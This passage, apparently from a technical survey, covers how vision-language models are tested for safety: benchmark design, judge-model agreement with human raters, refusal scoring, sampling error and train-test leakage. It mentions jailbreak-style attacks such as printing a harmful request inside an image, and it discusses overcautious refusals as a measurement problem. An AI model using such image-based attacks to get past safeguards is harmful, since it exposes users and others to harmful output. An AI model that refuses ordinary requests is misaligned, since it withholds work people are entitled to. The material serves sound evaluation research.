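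Each item in SIUO, short for "safe inputs but unsafe output", pairs a safe picture with safe text so that the two are unsafe together. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that it has 167 items in nine areas, including self-harm, illegal activities and privacy. According to *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024), a model must integrate the picture with the text, know the relevant facts, and reason about what the user might intend and what would follow from its advice. The score alone doesn't show which of these abilities a failing model lacked. Besides harmless items, VLSU also includes unsafe ones that require considering the picture and text together.

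MSTS takes a similar approach but uses very simple prompts. Each of its 200 cases pairs one clear photograph with a short phrase that uses a word like "this" instead of naming the object. Each phrase is put into two templates, one where the user asks for advice and one where the user states an intention, for a total of 400 prompts. Röttger and colleagues also wrote a text-only version of each prompt and translated the prompts into ten languages. These versions exposed weaknesses that the English prompts with pictures would have missed. For example, MiniCPM-V 2.6, an open model, responded unsafely to 3.0% of the advice prompts in English and 36.5% in Hindi.

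Some of these benchmarks leave current models little room to improve. Wu and colleagues report that Qwen3-VL-8B, before any further tuning, already responded harmlessly to 97.0% of MM-SafetyBench and 98.2% of SIUO, but to only 60.0% of their JailBreakV items. Scores should also be reported for each benchmark separately, because an average can hide a decline on one of them. Supervised tuning on ContraSafe-VL raised the older Qwen2-VL-7B's average over eight benchmarks from 71.5% to 87.1%, while its JailBreakV score fell from 72.5% to 54.3%.

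### Refusal phrases, judge models and human raters

Matching responses against a list of refusal phrases is cheap and repeatable, but it misclassifies responses that decline in words not on the list, or that apologise and then help anyway. A judge model processes the whole response and can classify both cases correctly, but it also makes mistakes, and its results may change when its provider updates it. Human rating is slow and expensive, but researchers check the other two methods against human labels.

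Zong and colleagues scored the same responses with a list of refusal phrases and with Llama Guard. Of LLaVA-v1.5-7B's responses to the harmful XSTest questions, phrase matching counted 53 as answers, but Llama Guard classified only 22 (11.0%) as harmful. For the 13B model, the attack success rate was 10.0% by phrase matching and 1.0% by Llama Guard. Many of the responses without a refusal phrase were apparently harmless, but Llama Guard also misses some harm. It classified a fake product review as safe, which is partly why Zong and colleagues kept phrase matching as their main method.

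The choice of scoring method can reverse a comparison. When scored by phrase matching, the 7B model was slightly safer on these questions after mixed tuning on VLGuard than after post-hoc tuning (4.0% against 6.0%), but when scored by Llama Guard, it was less safe (8.0% against 4.0%). The differences are four and eight questions out of 200, so neither result is firm. Still, a paper that used only one method would not have shown the disagreement.

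### How well judges agree with people

For MSTS, two annotators from a pool of 18 labelled each of 4,000 responses from ten models, following detailed guidelines. They agreed on whether a response was safe in 97.4% of cases. Because fewer than 5% of the responses were unsafe, two people labelling at random in those proportions would have agreed about 90% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.73, on a scale where 0 means raters agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 means they always agree. The annotators agreed less often (79.9%) on the detailed type of response, such as refusal or misunderstanding. A team of three experts settled all 803 cases in which the annotators disagreed on either label.

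Röttger and colleagues then had eight judge models label the same 4,000 responses. The table shows four of the judges. The last column, calculated from the other figures, gives the share of unsafe responses that a study would report if it relied on that judge.

| Judge | Unsafe responses it found | Flagged responses that were really unsafe | Unsafe rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | | | 4.5% |
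| GPT-4o | 91% | 19% | about 22% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68% | 53% | 5.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52% | 52% | 4.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 20% | 55% | 1.6% |

The same responses would therefore have an unsafe rate from 1.6% to about 22%, depending on the judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have produced the correct rate, but only because it missed about as many unsafe responses as it wrongly flagged safe ones. Nearly half of its flags were wrong, so its labels would have been a poor guide to which queries the models handled badly. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the best overall score and its labels matched the human ones in about 96% of cases, but almost half of its flags were also wrong. These judges date from 2024 and newer ones may do better, but a high overall agreement figure would not be enough to show it.

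An automated judge's false alarms inflate the measured unsafe rate more as the tested model gets safer. Zong and colleagues took 50 responses that GPT-4 had labelled safe and 50 that it had labelled unsafe, and one of the researchers labelled all 100 without seeing GPT-4's labels. The two agreed on 81. GPT-4 had flagged 42 of the 53 responses that the researcher considered unsafe and 8 of the 47 that the researcher considered safe. At the same error rates, if 50 of 1,000 responses were unsafe, GPT-4 would flag about 40 correctly and about 162 wrongly, so only about one flag in five would be right. The reported unsafe rate would be about 20% instead of 5%.

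A developer should check the automated judge on responses from the models under test, especially after tuning, when harmful responses have become rare. Liu and colleagues compared GPT-4 with three engineers on MM-SafetyBench and called it "on par" with manual review, but this is hard to use without an agreement rate. If labelling every response by hand is too expensive, people can check all the flagged responses and a random sample of the others to estimate how much harm the judge missed.

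Human raters can also compare responses directly. Zong and colleagues showed three evaluators pairs of responses to 30 queries from each VLGuard subset. Each pair had one response from before tuning and one from after, and the evaluators weren't told which was which. For the 7B LLaVA model, the evaluators preferred the tuned model's response in 93% of the Safe-Unsafe pairs and in 50% to 55% of the Safe-Safe pairs. This is good evidence that tuning helped on harmful queries without making ordinary answers worse. But the comparison doesn't measure the unsafe rate, because the better of two responses may still be harmful.

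Current studies often use different judges to measure different things. Wu and colleagues used SingGuard-8B, a guard model, to decide whether responses were harmful, and Gemma-4-31B to identify refusals of harmless queries. SingGuard-8B had also helped label their training queries, so training and test were not fully independent.

### When an irrelevant answer counts as safe

A model that misreads the picture may give an answer unrelated to the harmful request. Liu and colleagues count such an answer as a failed attack, which is reasonable if the only question is whether the response did harm. But they found that some models seemed safe because they couldn't read the text in the picture, gave too little detail, or described the picture when asked for something else. IDEFICS, one of the 12 models they tested, had a low attack success rate (ASR) largely because its responses were irrelevant.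 Liu and colleagues therefore also report a refusal rate, the share of responses that begin by declining.

Röttger and colleagues build this distinction into their labels. A response is "safe by design" if the model recognises the danger, and "safe by accident" if it is harmless only because the model misunderstood, asked for clarification it shouldn't have needed, or answered with nonsense. The table gives percentages of the responses to the 400 MSTS prompts. The last column covers a subset of the safe-by-design responses.

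| Model | Unsafe | Safe by accident | Safe by design | Plain refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 7.3 | 53.0 | 39.7 | 24.2 |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 7.3 | 9.0 | 83.7 | 4.0 |
| Idefics3-8B | 4.5 | 42.0 | 53.4 | 1.2 |
| Cambrian-8B | 2.5 | 13.8 | 83.8 | 35.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 2.5 | 97.5 | 0.2 |

Idefics3 does better than MiniCPM if irrelevant answers count as safe, but much worse if the model has to recognise the danger. Qwen2-VL and MiniCPM have the same unsafe rate, but Qwen2-VL recognised the danger less than half as often. This matters for safety tuning because later training may improve the model's vision, and some of the responses that were safe only because the model misread the picture may then become harmful.

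Later evaluations separate these questions further. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026) builds on MSTS and uses human raters to judge separately whether the model recognised the picture and whether its response was safe. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a response's basic reliability, its actual exposure to risk and the quality of its defensive behaviour.

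### When a refusal counts as success

The last column of the MSTS table shows how much a model's ranking can depend on the definition of a refusal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave almost no plain refusals, in which a model declines without referring to the specifics of the prompt. In 95.5% of its responses, it explicitly told the user not to do the dangerous thing or discouraged it. A scoring rule that accepted only plain refusals would therefore rank it last of the five models and Cambrian first. An explicit warning is also usually more useful than a plain refusal to someone about to do something dangerous. MSTS treats both as equally safe, and the Japanese evaluation criticises it for ignoring how informative a safe response is.

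When a test has no harmless controls, counting refusals as success also rewards overcautious models, such as the LLaVA model tuned on VLGuard alone. Evaluations should report the refusal rate on harmless queries alongside the ASR, using the same definition of a refusal for both. A single score that subtracts one from the other would hide which had changed.

### When one failure in several attempts counts

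Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of answering any harmful query harmfully on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in k attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

If a model has a 5% chance of answering any query harmfully on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one harmful answer to a query is 23% after five attempts and 40% after ten. If another model always answers the same 5% of queries harmfully and never the rest, its rate stays at 5% however many attempts the tester makes. A test with one attempt per query can't distinguish the two models, although a persistent user would get harmful answers to far more queries from the first.

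Röttger and colleagues sampled one response per prompt because of the cost of human labels, and they list this as a limitation. Zong and colleagues had the models always choose the most likely next token, so their results are repeatable but don't show how often a harmful answer would occur under ordinary settings. The worst-of-three score that Gulati and Raval used for their Gemma model is stricter than either and can't be compared with an average over single attempts.

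The scoring rule has to specify the number of attempts, how to combine their results, the sampling settings, and the maximum response length. Length matters because a response can begin cautiously and become harmful later. Zong and colleagues stopped responses after 256 tokens, which would miss any harmful content after that point.

### Sampling error

A test set is a sample of the queries that it could have contained, so another equally good sample would give a somewhat different score. For a rate p measured on n independent items, the usual 95% margin of error is

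1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model refuses 70% of 200 harmful queries, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 · √(0.7 · 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.064, or about 6 points, so the result is compatible with a true refusal rate from about 64% to 76%. Halving the margin takes four times as many queries, or 800. MSTS has ten prompts for each hazard, so the margin at 70% would be 28 points, which is too wide to draw conclusions about a single hazard.

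MM-SafetyBench has a "tiny" version with 168 questions drawn at random from the full 1,680. LLaVA-v1.5-7B had an attack success rate (ASR) of 72.1% on the full version and 77.3% on the tiny one, apparently with the same type of picture. The margin of error for 168 questions at that level is almost 7 points, so the 5-point difference could easily be due to which questions were drawn.

The margin-of-error formula doesn't work when the observed rate is zero, because the margin would also be zero. If none of n responses is harmful, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 0 harmful responses out of 400 on MSTS, so its true rate on similar prompts could be as high as 0.75%.

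A dataset may have fewer independent items than rows. The 5,040 items in MM-SafetyBench are 1,680 questions with three pictures each, and a model that answers a question with one picture will often answer it with another. At an ASR of 72%, the margin of error would be 1.2 points for 5,040 independent items and 2.1 points for 1,680. The true margin lies between the two. Resampling whole questions, with all their pictures, estimates it better than treating every row as independent.

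These margins don't include judge error. If a judge's figure is 22% where people find 4.5%, adding items will narrow the margin around 22% without correcting the error.

### Comparing two models item by item

Suppose a model refuses 70% of 200 harmful queries before tuning and 76% after. If the two rates came from separate sets of 200 queries, the margin of error for the difference would be 8.7 points, so the 6-point gain could be chance. But evaluations normally give the tuned and untuned models the same queries. Then only the queries that one model refuses and the other answers show which model refuses more often. The table shows two ways to get the same pair of rates.

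| | Models differ on 16 queries | Models differ on 76 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Both refuse | 138 | 108 |
| Only the untuned model refuses | 2 | 32 |
| Only the tuned model refuses | 14 | 44 |
| Neither refuses | 46 | 16 |
| Refusal rate before and after | 70% and 76% | 70% and 76% |
| Gain with 95% margin | 6 ± 3.8 points | 6 ± 8.5 points |

If b is the number of queries that only the tuned model refuses and c the number that only the untuned model refuses, the gain is (b − c) / n, and its margin is

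1.96 · √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

With 14 queries against 2, the gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. By McNemar's test, a split at least this uneven would occur about four times in a thousand if tuning had no effect on the refusal rate. With 44 against 32, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five. Readers can't distinguish these cases if a paper reports only 70% and 76%, so developers should publish the result for every item, which is all the test requires.

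Published score differences between good models often amount to a handful of items. On SIUO, Wu and colleagues report 98.8% for Qwen2-VL-7B tuned on their own preference data and 97.0% for the same model tuned on SPA-VL, or about two harmful responses versus five. On JailBreakV, their InternVL model scored 86.1% when tuned on their data and 87.1% when tuned on BeaverTails-V, a difference of three items if the benchmark had 280. Neither result shows which dataset is better.

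The item results also show where tuning made the model worse. In the right-hand column of the table, the tuned model answers 32 harmful queries that the untuned model refused. A developer who reads those 32 may find that they share a type of picture or a way of asking, which the overall 6-point gain would not show.

Even a clear difference on the same test items applies only to the two models tested. Retraining a model on the same data in a different order can change its score, so Wu and colleagues average their safety results over three random seeds. Showing that one tuning set is better than another requires several training runs on each, as well as enough test items.

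## Checking that training and test data do not overlap

A safety score should show how a model handles requests it has not trained on. If the safety-tuning set contains some of the test items, or close copies of them, the model can refuse those from memory and the score will be too high. Researchers call this leakage or contamination. Decontamination means finding and removing the matching training items. Finding matches is harder for VLMs than for text-only models, because each item has a picture and a query, and either can recur without the other.

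### How four datasets separate training from test

Zong and colleagues took VLGuard's training images from the training splits of its source datasets and its test images from their test splits. The images therefore don't overlap, as long as the sources' own splits don't. But VLGuard's training and test sets have the same sources, harm categories and query writer.

SPA-VL keeps 7,530 of its items for validation and testing. Its training set has about three queries per picture, and a dataset like that has to be split by picture, with all the queries about a picture in the same set. If a developer instead set aside a random tenth of the queries for testing, a test query's picture would be absent from the training data only if the other two queries about it were also set aside. The chance of that is about 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, so about 99% of the test queries would use pictures the model had trained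 on.

Ding and colleagues split MIS by how openly harmful the wording was, so its test set differs from its training set in one known way, but the same pipeline produced both. HoliSafe's training and test sets were also built by a single process.

Each of these splits covers only one dataset, so a developer who combines several datasets can easily include a test picture in the training data while following every split. For example, because HoliSafe reuses VLGuard pictures, a developer who trains on HoliSafe and tests on VLGuard has to find out which part of VLGuard those pictures came from.

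### What can be shared

| Shared between training and test | What the model may have learned |
|---|---|
| Picture and query together | the response to that item |
| Picture only | to refuse whenever that picture appears |
| Query only | to refuse that query, whatever the picture |
| Query template | to react to a stock opening or sentence pattern |
| Image source | to react to the look of a collection |
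| Query-writing model | to react to that model's habits of wording |
| Judge model | the judge's idea of harm, including its mistakes |

A search for matching items can find repeated pictures and queries, but it can't find a shared image source or query writer when no single item is repeated. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), which describes the training of Apertus 1.5, an openly documented model family from Swiss public institutions, gives an example from outside safety. In RSRCC, one of the image datasets used, 97.6% of 52,944 yes-or-no questions have the answer "yes". On a test drawn from the same source, a model that always answered "yes" would be right about 97.6% of the time, even if the test repeated no training item.

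### Shared pictures and a shared judge in ContraSafe-VL

For ContraSafe-VL, Wu and colleagues took training pictures from SPA-VL and BeaverTails-V, among other sources, and also used both datasets as tests. They report that no picture-and-query pair from either test appears in their training data. Three SPA-VL test pictures do appear, each with a different text than in the test.

The three overlapping pictures can hardly affect the result. The untuned models' scores on SPA-VL are all multiples of 1/265, which suggests a test of 265 items, so the three pictures would make up about 1.1% of it. Untuned Qwen2-VL-7B already responded harmlessly to 80% of the test. If it responded harmfully to these items at the same 20% rate as the whole test, leakage could add at most about 0.2 points. However, the count of three depends on whether an edited copy qualifies as the same picture. ContraSafe-VL contains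 many edited pictures, and a search for exact copies would miss any made from test pictures.

The training labels and the test scores both depend on SingGuard-8B. It voted with Qwen3.5-397B and Gemma-4-31B on which training queries were safe, and it later scored the tuned models' responses for harm. Suppose SingGuard-8B and one of the other voters both fail to detect a certain kind of fraud. The vote then labels such queries safe, and the tuned models learn to answer them. SingGuard-8B scores those answers as harmless, so the score doesn't reveal the mistake.

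Using SingGuard-8B in both the labelling and the test may have only a small effect, since it had one vote in three and judged queries in the training data but responses in the test. But the differences it could affect are also small. On Qwen2-VL-7B, preference training with ContraSafe-VL gave an average safety score of 96.9%, compared with 95.5% for MM-RLHF, the next-best preference data. Rescoring a sample of both models' responses, using people or a judge that took no part in the labelling, would show whether ContraSafe-VL's lead depends on SingGuard-8B.

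Using models from different developers for different jobs reduces this risk. For one of their dialogue datasets, Xu and colleagues had a MiniMax model write the conversations and a Qwen model judge them, to limit bias from any one model. Models from different developers can still miss the same problems, so such judges' decisions are worth checking against people's.

### One dataset as training data and as an outside test

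Some papers train on SPA-VL, as Lou and colleagues did, while others use it as an out-of-distribution test, with items from a different source or process than the training data. In *One Anchor for All*, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) tuned three VLMs on English samples from Lingua-SafetyBench, a safety benchmark in ten languages. They tested the models on other samples from the same benchmark, on four languages they had kept out entirely, and on three separate datasets (SPA-VL, FigStep and a multilingual text benchmark).

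Shi and colleagues tuned Gemma-3-4B only on English but used five other languages to choose which parts of the model to update. Across these six languages, which they treat as in-distribution, the model's average attack success rate on image-based risks fell from 29.8% to 6.1%. The tuning therefore carried over to new items and, to some extent, to languages without training examples. This result doesn't show how the model handles requests from a different source, which the SPA-VL and FigStep tests measure.

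In a table that compares several tuning sets, the same test can be in-distribution for one model and out-of-distribution for another. Wu and colleagues tested models tuned on SPA-VL, BeaverTails-V, MM-RLHF and ContraSafe-VL on SPA-VL's test set. With Qwen2-VL-7B, the model tuned on SPA-VL scored 98.1% and the one tuned on MM-RLHF scored 99.3%, a difference of about three responses. Both scores are so close to 100% that any advantage from tuning on SPA-VL would be hard to detect. Before preference training, all of these models had also been tuned on ContraSafe-VL, which contains SPA-VL pictures, so none of them was new to the source.

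A paper that calls a test out-of-distribution should say which training data the test is outside of, including data from any earlier tuning stage. Otherwise, a reader who sees SPA-VL used as an out-of-distribution test in one paper may trust it as one in another paper, where the model has trained on it.

### How much leakage changes a score

Suppose 10% of the harmful test items leaked into the tuning set and the model always refuses them, while it refuses 60% of the rest. The reported refusal rate is

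0.10 × 100% + 0.90 × 60% = 64%

In general, if a share λ of the items leaked and the model refuses the others at a rate s, the score is

S = λ + (1 − λ)s

and the error is S − s = λ(1 − s). The same leak therefore adds more to the score of a weak model than to that of a strong one. At a true rate of 95%, a 10% leak adds only half a point. This can change a ranking. A model with a true refusal rate of 62% and no leaked items would score below the leaky model's 64%, although it is safer on new requests.

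If the developer knows which items leaked, the developer can leave them out of the score. For example, if a model refuses 640 of 1,000 harmful test items, including all 100 that leaked, its refusal rate is 64% on the full test and 60% (540 of 900) on the clean items. Publishing both figures makes comparison easier, since other papers will have used the full test. Leaked harmless items make the over-refusal rate too low if the tuning set contains helpful answers to them, because the model will seldom refuse those items.

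Decontamination reports often give the share of the *training set* that was removed, but the share of the *test set* that leaked is the relevant figure, because a small percentage of a large training set can match every item in a small benchmark.

### Finding and removing matching items

*20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), by the data-curation company DatologyAI, describes a decontamination procedure with two stages, one for pictures and one for text. A training item counts as leaked only if both match:

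1. An image encoder, DINOv2, converts every training and test picture into a vector. If a training picture's vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with that of any test picture, its item goes on to the text stage. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction.)
2. The program joins each item's question and answer, removes formatting, puts everything in lower case and divides the text into overlapping sequences of four words. If the test text has fewer than ten words, it uses sequences of three.
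3. It compares the training item with every test item and removes it if it contains at least 80% of the sequences of any of them.

The text measure is called containment:

C = |N(x_e) ∩ N(x_t)| / |N(x_e)|

N(x_e) is the set of word sequences in the test item, N(x_t) is the set in the training item, and bars denote the number of sequences in a set. The formula divides by the number of sequences in the test item alone because training texts are often longer. A training item may contain a whole test question within a long chain of reasoning, and dividing by the number of sequences in the training item would give a low score despite the match.

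The harmless test question "What does the sign above the door of this shop say?" has 11 words, which form eight four-word sequences. If a training question is identical except that it has "mean" in place of "say", only the last sequence differs, so containment is 7/8, or 88%, and the text counts as a match. If it instead has "notice" in place of "sign", four of the eight sequences differ. Containment falls to 50% and the check finds no match, although a reader would call the questions the same. A developer who had a language model rephrase old queries could therefore defeat the text check without intending to.

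The procedure requires both the picture and the text to match because either match alone is misleading. Many legitimate training datasets pair old pictures with new questions, and stock questions, such as asking for a chart's title, appear with thousands of unrelated pictures. For benchmarks with no useful text to compare, the procedure uses only the picture and requires a much stricter similarity of at least 0.995. The company tuned other thresholds by having a language model check samples of the flagged pairs.

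Across 62 evaluations, the procedure removed 0.19% of the training corpus. The baseline corpus had about ten million items, so this would be roughly 19,000 items. The largest shares matched VQAv2 and MathVista, which take images from the same sources as common training datasets.

*M3OPD-Reasoner* (Nguyen, Phan and colleagues, 2026) removes a sample from its image and video reasoning data if the sample contains at least half of the 13-word sequences in a benchmark question, or if the perceptual hash of one of its pictures differs from that of a benchmark picture by at most 4 bits. A perceptual hash is a short string of bits calculated from the broad pattern of light and dark in a picture, so resizing or recompressing the picture usually changes few of the bits.

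| | Text match | Picture match | Rule for removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| *20/20 Vision Language Models* | 80% of four-word sequences | vector similarity of 0.95 | both match |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 50% of 13-word sequences | hash distance of 4 or less | either matches |
| Xu and colleagues | similarity of 0.5 between word sequences | close perceptual hashes | text match for text data, picture match for image data |

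Matching on long word sequences gives few false alarms but misses short questions. The shop question has 11 words, so it contains no 13-word sequence. A 20-word question has eight, and all eight include words 8 to 13, so changing any one of those six words removes every match. Many safety queries are one short sentence, so developers need to match shorter sequences or compare meaning, for example by measuring the distance between vectors that represent the two texts.

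### False alarms

Xu and colleagues compared their text data for supervised fine-tuning with 595 benchmarks and checked samples of the matches by hand. Their filter flagged 9,114 items in the multilingual dataset PangeaInstruct. Of the 100 they inspected, about 71 were translated benchmark questions, which suggests about 6,500 among all the flagged items. Given the sampling error, the true share could be anywhere from roughly 62% to 80%. Translated benchmark items are a risk for safety data too. If a benchmark has the same query in ten languages, all ten versions belong on the same side of the train-test split.

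In EuroBlocks, another multilingual dataset, almost all the matches were false, but the filter still removed 60,367 of 346,751 items (17.4%), a third of everything it removed from the text data. In a set of instruction-following examples, most of the flagged items merely had a format similar to a benchmark's. Xu and colleagues kept the threshold anyway, to make sure they caught contaminated items, and did not consider the false alarms critical. False alarms matter more for a safety-tuning set, which is usually much smaller. Losing 17% of VLGuard's 3,023 training pairs would mean losing more than 500, perhaps including most of a small harm category, so it makes sense to inspect the matches before deleting them.

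Text matching did not work for the image datasets because stock prompts were so common that nearly every match was false. Xu and colleagues compared perceptual hashes instead, using about 950,000 benchmark pictures. This worked for near-copies of ordinary photographs but gave false matches for satellite and medical pictures, whose overall patterns vary little. The researchers had to set the thresholds for those pictures by hand.

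### Adapting the filters to safety data

These three pipelines are general, and their developers used them mainly on reasoning, document and question-answering data. None of the pipelines compares datasets such as VLGuard, SPA-VL and HoliSafe with one another, so a developer who combines those datasets has to compare them. Some of the pipelines' rules also need to change.

DatologyAI joins questions and answers when checking for overlap because the combination is more distinctive than a question alone. A safety test item has no target response, so only the queries can be compared, and there will be more false matches between stock queries.

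Keeping training items that repeat a test picture with a new question is riskier for safety benchmarks than for tests of chart reading. Remembering a chart doesn't give away the answer to a different question about it. In VLGuard's Unsafe subset, however, the picture itself is harmful, so a model that learned to refuse one question about a hateful meme may refuse another because it remembers the meme. For tests of harmful pictures, a picture match should therefore be enough to remove the training item. If the harm is in the query, as in VLGuard's Safe-Unsafe subset, a training item that repeats the query with a new picture should also be removed.

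Benchmarks that use pictures of printed text, such as FigStep, need a third approach. Their pictures can have similar perceptual hashes even when the printed words differ, and the accompanying text may be the same for every item. A developer can use character recognition to extract the words from each picture and compare them with the text of the training queries.

If the developer finds matching items before training, it is better to remove them from the tuning set, because scores on the full benchmark then remain comparable with published results. After training, the developer can only remove them from the benchmark or retrain the model without them.

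Decontamination should also come after any step in which a model writes or rewrites training data. The model that writes the queries may have been trained on a public benchmark from 2023 and could reproduce its questions. A filter that ran only on the source datasets would miss them.

### What the developer can't check

Filtering requires access to the training data, and the developer of a safety-tuning set has their own items but usually not the data used to train the backbone. *20/20 Vision Language Models* acknowledges that its procedure can't remove what the language model memorised in its earlier training. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, note that training corpora are often undisclosed and that many recent models come without any report of decontamination.

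Leakage into the backbone affects the measured gain differently from leakage into the tuning set. Suppose 10% of the test items leaked into the backbone's training data, and the backbone memorized them and already refuses them all. If tuning raises its refusal rate on the other items from 60% to 80%, its overall score rises from 64% to 82%. This 18-point gain is smaller than the 20-point gain on clean items, even though the leak inflates both scores. If the same 10% had leaked only into the tuning set, the score would rise from 60% to 82%, overstating the gain by two points. Testing the backbone under the same conditions as the tuned model therefore protects fairly well against leakage from earlier training, at least if tuning doesn't change how the model responds to memorized items.

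A comparison between different backbones has no such protection, because one may have trained on the benchmark and the other not. If a model is closed, nobody outside the company can check. A private test set written after both models were released avoids this problem the first time it is used. But testing a closed model through its provider's service gives the provider the test prompts, so the set may not stay private.

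### Detecting leakage from a model's answers

A tester who doesn't have the training data can still look for signs of memorisation in the model's answers. Park and colleagues altered the pictures in benchmark questions so that a different answer became correct. In a question about a speed limit, for example, they changed the number on the sign. A model that works out the answer from the picture should give the new answer, while one that has memorised the item may give the old one.

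To make an altered item, they picked a new answer at random from the available choices. GPT-4o wrote a detailed description of a picture in which that answer would be right, and an image generator drew that picture, following the outlines of the original. People then removed pairs that no longer had a clear answer. This left 478 of the 1,500 questions in MMStar, a benchmark of visual reasoning, and 440 of the 765 in RealWorldQA.

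Park and colleagues deliberately trained two models on the benchmarks, so they knew which versions were contaminated. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MMStar for the versions trained with LoRA. An epoch is one pass through the data.

| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, clean | 37.8 | 69.3 | +31.5 |
| after one epoch on the test | 52.5 | 44.2 | −8.3 |
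| after three epochs | 54.3 | 38.2 | −16.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, clean | 62.0 | 78.2 | +16.2 |
| after one epoch on the test | 78.4 | 71.3 | −7.1 |
| after three epochs | 96.0 | 63.6 | −32.3 |

The clean models scored higher on the altered questions than on the originals, because the altered ones were easier, while the contaminated models scored lower, even when they had been trained on the test only once. In this experiment, a fall in accuracy is therefore good evidence of contamination, even without a clean model for comparison.

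Other methods were less reliable. One compares models' answers to questions asked without the picture, on the theory that a model can answer these correctly only if it remembers them. This method detected most of the contaminated models. But after three epochs of standard fine-tuning, the contaminated LLaVA-v1.5-7B answered 8.7% correctly without the picture, compared with 19.4% for the clean version, so the method made it appear the less contaminated of the two.

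The experiment contaminated the models with the whole benchmark, but an accidental leak may involve only part of it. If 10% of the questions had leaked, and accuracy on the leaked and unleaked questions changed as in the table, LLaVA's overall accuracy would rise by about 27 points on the altered version (0.9 × 31.5 − 0.1 × 16.2), so the overall comparison would miss the leak. Park and colleagues point out that testers can also compare the answers item by item, which is more useful when only some items are suspect.

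MMStar and RealWorldQA test ability, but the same idea could be applied to safety. A tester could alter a picture so that a request the model should decline becomes one it should answer. A model that had memorised the item would probably still refuse, but so would an overcautious model or one that ignores pictures, even if it had never seen the item. To tell these cases apart, the tester needs new pairs of original and altered pictures, made in the same way from unpublished pictures. If the model handles the new pairs well but fails on the altered benchmark items, memorisation is the likelier explanation.

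### Test items that change

Another approach is to keep changing the test. *SDEval* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) generates new versions of existing safety items by replacing words with synonyms, rephrasing sentences, mixing languages, redrawing pictures from a description, adding objects, or moving text into the picture. GPT-4o checks that generated pictures keep the originals' essential content.

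For their main experiment, they applied the two changes that had the greatest effect to two safety benchmarks, MLLMGuard and VLSBench. These changes were word replacement and printing the request in the picture, as FigStep does. The MLLMGuard columns give the share of responses that were safe and responsible, and the VLSBench columns give the share that refused or warned the user.

| Model | MLLMGuard, original | MLLMGuard, changed | VLSBench, original | VLSBench, changed |
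|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 56.4% | 51.9% | 47.3% | 44.3% |
| GPT-4o | 40.4% | 24.7% | 58.5% | 52.8% |
| InternVL3-78B | 39.0% | 21.4% | 13.8% | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 44.0% | 34.0% | 9.9% | 9.4% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 18.8% | 14.7% | 6.6% | 3.3% |

Wang and colleagues found that all 17 models they tested did worse on both changed benchmarks. They take this as a sign that benchmark data has leaked into training and that the models may have memorized which answers are safe. But they also present the changes as making the test harder, and a harder test lowers scores even without a leak. Printing a request in a picture is a known attack, so it would likely have some effect anyway.

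LLaVA-v1.5-7B came out in 2023, before MLLMGuard and VLSBench, so it can't have been trained on their finished items, although some of the source pictures may have been in its training data. Its scores still fell, by 4.2 points on MLLMGuard and by half on VLSBench. In a separate experiment with InternVL-Chat-V1.5, adding a request to answer step by step lowered the share of safe and responsible answers from 40.2% to 31.0%. The picture and the original question were unchanged, so a model that had memorised the item should still have recognised it. Difficulty or sensitivity to the prompt explains these falls better than memorisation does.

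Claude 4 Sonnet's results on VLSBench are also hard to explain as a failure to recall memorized refusals, because the model refused more of the changed items than of the originals (18.8% against 11.8%). The share of responses with a warning, however, fell from 35.5% on the originals to 25.4% on the changed items.

Changing test items is still useful for judging a safety-tuning set if the developer tests the model on both versions before and after tuning. If tuning raises the refusal rate by 20 points on the original harmful items but by only 5 on the reworded ones, the extra difficulty of the reworded items can't easily explain the 15-point gap, because it was also present before tuning. Either the tuning data overlaps with the original items or the model has learned something specific to their wording. Searching the tuning set for matches can then show whether overlap is the cause.

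## Making the right answer depend on the image

Even a test set that shares nothing with the tuning set can fail to measure how a VLM uses images. If the text of a harmful query already states the danger, a model can refuse correctly without using the image. Hu and colleagues call this visual leakage. They looked for it because of a puzzling earlier result, in which safety training on text alone did at least as well on image-and-text benchmarks as training that included images.

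### How much the text gives away

Hu and colleagues had a judge model label the queries in four benchmarks twice, once with the picture and once from the text alone. The table, calculated from their figures, shows what share of the queries judged unsafe with the picture were also judged unsafe from the text alone.

| Benchmark | Judge: Llama Guard 3 Vision | Judge: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| SafeBench, the questions behind FigStep | 99% | 93% |
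| JailBreakV, about 280 plain queries | 99% | 96% |
| HarmBench, the 110 items with pictures | 97% | 92% |
| VLSafe, 1,110 prompts with ordinary photographs | nearly 100% | 100% |

The labels in the Llama Guard column are less convincing than GPT-4o's. A judge that makes little use of pictures will give an item the same label both times, which this method counts as leakage. Llama Guard 3 Vision may well be such a judge, since it found only 20% of the unsafe responses in the MSTS comparison. Even by GPT-4o's labels, the picture was needed for at most 8% of the unsafe items in each of the four benchmarks.

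The SafeBench result also depends on how the tester presents the questions. FigStep's attack prints the request in the picture, but the version that Hu and colleagues examined apparently repeated it in the text. If the text is only a stock instruction that refers to the picture, it reveals little about the request.

### Taking the danger out of the text

Hu and colleagues built VLSBench so that the text would sound harmless on its own. The work had four steps:

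1. GPT-4o took a list of harmful objects and situations and wrote a picture description and a harmful query for each. In parallel, Qwen2-VL-72B wrote harmful queries about pictures from existing datasets.
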